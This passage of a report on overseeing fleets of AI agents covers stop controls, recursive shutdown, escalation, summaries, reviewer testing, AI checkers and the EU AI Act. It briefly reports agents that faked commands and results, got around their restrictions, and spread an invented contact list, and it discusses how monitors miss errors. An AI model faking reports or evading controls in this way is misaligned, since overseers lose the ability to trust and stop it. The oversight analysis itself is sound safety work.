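A limit or a stop is useful only if it reaches every agent that is acting. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. To prevent this, the software should check the agent's current authority immediately before each commitment.

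Sub-agents are harder to reach. If a coordinating agent starts five others and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents. Stopping only the coordinator leaves 30 running, possibly with nobody aware of them. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which every agent that stops also sends a stop command to the agents it started. If one of the five middle agents has crashed, though, the five it started may never get the command. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a maximum lifespan and capping how many can run at once. With a 15-minute lifespan that only a running coordinator can renew, agents that missed the command would stop within 15 minutes.

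A company can also withdraw the permissions its agents need to act. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a public register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Withdrawing an agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, and other companies' systems would refuse to deal with the agent or its sub-agents. The register would also record how long the agents kept running after losing their authority.

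This could help when a company cannot find all of its own agents. But it works only with companies that check the register, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits. They also leave practical testing as an open question.

### What happens if nobody answers

A pause gives the overseer more time, but someone still has to respond. At $100 a minute, leaving the purchasing agents paused for eight hours overnight would cost $48,000, nearly as much as the company can tolerate. The company therefore needs to decide beforehand what happens if the first person called doesn't respond.

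If the first person doesn't respond within 10 minutes, the software might call a second, preferably someone who isn't in the same meeting or on the same telephone network. If nobody has responded after 20 minutes, it could cancel whatever it still can and let a simple program reorder essentials from a fixed list, much as a car with automated lane keeping stops by itself if its driver doesn't respond.

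Letting the agents resume if nobody objects would treat an absent overseer as if they had approved. It would be more convenient, but it makes sense only where a long pause is more dangerous than letting the agents continue.

### A summary that takes 15 seconds to read

The person who answers needs to find out quickly what has happened. The captain of Flight 447 returned to the cockpit within a minute but never received a clear account from his colleagues. A summary with fixed fields makes it harder to leave out something important.

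Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a travel request. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent asks for them.

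For the purchasing agents, the summary might say that all 20 agents stopped at 2:03 p.m. after spending $5,000 in 50 seconds. It would add that all ten orders were for printer ink from one supplier, that the company can cancel them until 2:17, and that the supplier's agent is still running. An overseer could read this in about 15 seconds and know which decision was urgent.

Software should fill in the fields from payment records and other data that the agents cannot change, since some of the agents in the July attack faked commands and results. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw record of its actions.

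A company can also test whether its summaries work. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers finished tasks and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. The company would record how long they took, what they missed and how confident they were. If reviewers were quick and confident but wrong, that would be a warning that the summaries may not be working.

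### Keeping the overseer able to respond

A reviewer may not read even a good summary if it is the fiftieth that day. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, depending on how risky the decisions are. The organisation would monitor how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

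Software can do the first two within seconds. In the earlier example of a shared disruption, 1,000 agents sent 100 requests a minute to a team that could answer 40. Pausing the 640 least urgent agents would cut the requests to 36 a minute, which the team could handle with an average wait of about 8 seconds. Somebody has to rank the agents beforehand, because nobody would have time during the disruption.

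Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agents' output to test whether reviewers catch mistakes, which workload figures don't measure. A reviewer who misses one might get a break, different work or more training. Reid and colleagues recommend also replaying past near misses, and comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what a careful reviewer finds given plenty of time.

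Anthropic's study of permission prompts used essentially this method, which is how it found that the testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But a company has to plant many errors to learn much about one person. To be 95% confident that an overseer misses fewer than one in ten, it would have to plant 29 and the overseer would have to catch them all, which takes more than three months at two a week. The errors must also be harmless if somebody approves them.

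The method has other drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. People may also learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

Drills also test, for example, whether the stop control works and whether the overseer can reach it at night. Reid and colleagues recommend causing faults in a test version of the system, such as missing sub-agents, late replies and tools that contradict each other. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people to keep them in practice. For example, a buyer who places one order in twenty by hand will have a better idea of what printer ink should cost.

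Reid et al. and Mitchell et al. propose these measures but did not test how much each one helps. The case for them rests largely on older forms of automation, such as those in aviation and process plants. A company that adopts them would have to measure the effect on its own overseers.

### Who can stop another company's agents?

A company that owns every agent involved can take all of these measures. The table shows how that changes across the three levels of governance that Reid and colleagues distinguish.

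| Level | Who can stop the whole group | What a company can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation runs all the agents | That organisation | Stop any agent and reverse internal changes |
| Federated: several organisations have agreed on rules | Whoever operates the shared system, if the rules allow it | Stop its own agents and require a person's approval for large commitments |
| Open: the agents share no common authority | Nobody | Stop its own agents, limit its losses and refuse to deal with others |

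The two booksellers were at the federated level, because both sold through Amazon, which could have suspended both listings. A marketplace can monitor all the participants' agents and notice a loop that no single seller would see. Reid and colleagues suggest that it respond in stages, first limiting how fast agents can act and then pausing them all. It could also require a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. The participants have to agree on such rules before a crisis, including who may trigger a halt and how to settle disputes afterwards.

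Reid and colleagues want the trigger for a circuit breaker that protects a shared resource to be secret, to stop agents from gaming it. Secrecy would make it harder for agents to rush to act just before a halt, but it would also make halts harder for owners to plan for. Stock exchanges publish their limits, and the evidence on whether traders rush to beat them is mixed.

On the open internet, a halt would have to work across platforms run by different operators. Reid and colleagues say that no standards body has brought those operators together to arrange one. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that halted everyone's agents and interrupted their business. Until that changes, a company with agents on the open internet has to assume that nobody will stop the other agents, and set its own limits low enough that the company survives if they keep running.

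A company may not realise which level it is at. If it builds a service agent for human customers and one of them sends an AI agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't control. The purchasing company in the example is in the same position once its suppliers use agents to sell. Its spending limit stops only its own side of the loop. That may be enough with one supplier, but not if many other buyers keep the loop going.

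### When stopping is dangerous

Some activities have no safe state. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and a hospital whose purchasing agents are paused for two days may run out of medicines.

Often the agents can fall back on something simpler. The hospital could repeat last week's orders for essential medicines while a person investigates, which might waste some money but would keep the wards supplied. Auto GCAS similarly puts the fighter into stable flight before the pilot takes over again. These fallbacks work only if somebody has built and tested them. They can also become unsafe, as in an epidemic, when last week's orders would be dangerously small.

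If no fallback is good enough, the organisation can slow the agents enough for a person to keep up, or not use them for that task. Reid and colleagues treat not deploying as a normal outcome of a risk assessment. This option gives up the most, but nuclear regulators impose something like it when they refuse to rely on an operator during the first half hour.

### False halts and simultaneous halts

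Limits also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. In the purchasing example, a false halt costs $1,000 if the overseer takes 10 minutes. With only an alarm at $5,000, the agents would spend another $60,000 during the handover, and up to $10,000 in orders could still be on the way, for a total of as much as $75,000. The automatic pause keeps that loss to $16,200, a saving of $58,800, so it is worthwhile if at least one halt in about 60 is real.

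The calculation might not persuade a manager who sees 59 false halts before the real one. SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), an opinion piece by the industry adviser Jason Bloomberg, predicts that businesses will put speed ahead of safeguards that slow their agents down. Bloomberg offers no data, but his prediction fits the case of Citigroup, which loosened the limit during the pandemic and left it that way for two years. One remedy would be to make every increase in a limit expire after a month unless someone outside the sales or trading team renews it.

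Bloomberg also mentions *jidoka*, a manufacturing principle that lets any worker who notices a defect stop production without fear of blame. The same protection would help overseers of AI agents, who will probably hesitate when an alarm is real if managers criticise them for every false one.

Halts can also do harm when many agents stop at once, as trading firms did in the Flash Crash. Slowing agents down before stopping them makes the change less abrupt, and a halt imposed by the marketplace applies to everyone equally. The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 offers some support for marketplace halts. The problem remains for agents at the open level, because nobody coordinates their halts.

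### A checker with the same blind spots

Spending limits are simple, but many dangerous actions don't involve large sums, so companies also use AI models to check what agents do. These checkers may make the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which pairs of models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

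Suppose that agents make a mistake in 1% of their actions. A checker that misses 10% of mistakes lets through one bad action in every 1,000 actions. If the checker shares the agents' blind spots and misses 60% of their mistakes, it lets through six in 1,000, and a company that tested it on other agents' mistakes would not know that the rate was this high.

Using a checker from another company should help somewhat. But the agents in the AI Village came from several companies, and the invented contact list still spread among them. Reid and colleagues conclude that variety can weaken a chain of errors without preventing it.

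Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, which shows that an AI checker can do far better than hurried people. However, the researchers had planted those commands, so the result doesn't measure how well the check catches mistakes that come from the agent's own blind spots. A fixed limit that applies whatever the checker decides is more dependable. A program that adds up spending needs no judgement, so no argument from a language model can get a $40,000 order of printer ink past it. The program still needs accurate prices, as Citigroup's missing data feed showed.

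### A crisis that nobody planned for

The company in the example has limited its agents' spending, but they could harm it without spending anything, for example by sending confidential prices to a competitor. Any list of limits reflects the failures people thought of. Spain's grid, for instance, had automatic defences against falling frequency, but the blackout came from rising voltage.

Limits on general resources cover more kinds of failure than limits aimed at particular failures, because most large crises among agents require many actions, messages or network connections, whatever the agents are trying to do. Reid and colleagues also recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and services, so that anything unforeseen is blocked by default. OpenAI intended its test agents to work separately, so a rule blocking contact between agents would have taken effect at the first message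 instead of after 63,000.

That is easy to say afterwards, and the agents had found ways around their restrictions anyway. Approved lists also make agents less useful, because much of their value comes from finding solutions that nobody specified. A slow failure can also stay within every limit. Agents that pay 3% too much for everything would cost the company $720 a day without setting off an alarm. A person who regularly reviews the results without waiting for an alarm can find problems like this, and has time to think about them.

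### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and halt it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

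*Article 14* sets no deadline for the stop to work or for the overseer to respond. But it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could reasonably argue that a button nobody can press in time is not effective. The article is about individual systems, but it covers foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse to include foreseeable interactions with other AI systems, so providers cannot simply ignore loops between agents.

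These duties are law but do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, says that the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

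Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the 2026 changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gained time for itself. The delay also gives companies time to measure how long their overseers need. But many groups of agents will never fall under Article 14. An agent that buys office supplies is probably not high-risk, so its owner will have to decide how much oversight it needs.

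### Who takes the blame?

A company can appoint an overseer without giving that person a realistic chance to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that such a person may end up taking the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish says that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

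If the purchasing company had only an alarm, its overseer would be in this position. The agents could lose $60,000 before even a conscientious person gained control, but investigators would find a named employee who had received an alert and failed to stop them.

Courts sometimes hold companies responsible, not just the operator. A court convicted Air France and Airbus over Flight 447, though it took almost 17 years. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after incidents including the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These cases suggest that companies cannot count on an employee or a machine to take the blame, but they don't show how often an overseer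 does.

An overseer should still be named, because otherwise nobody would clearly have the duty to set the limits, answer the telephone or decide when paused agents may restart. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an AI agent, and argue that every agent needs an identifiable person who answers for its actions and its safeguards. People the agents harm also need someone to contact, as San Francisco's emergency dispatchers did when Waymo's cars blocked the streets.

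The named person should answer for things they can control. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers should not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers should reward careful review instead of speed. At the purchasing company, a senior manager who can change the system should answer for the spending limits, the drills and the number of people on call. The employee on duty should answer for what they do once the agents have stopped. If that employee responds within the 10 minutes the company planned for, the manager is responsible for the $16,200 already lost.
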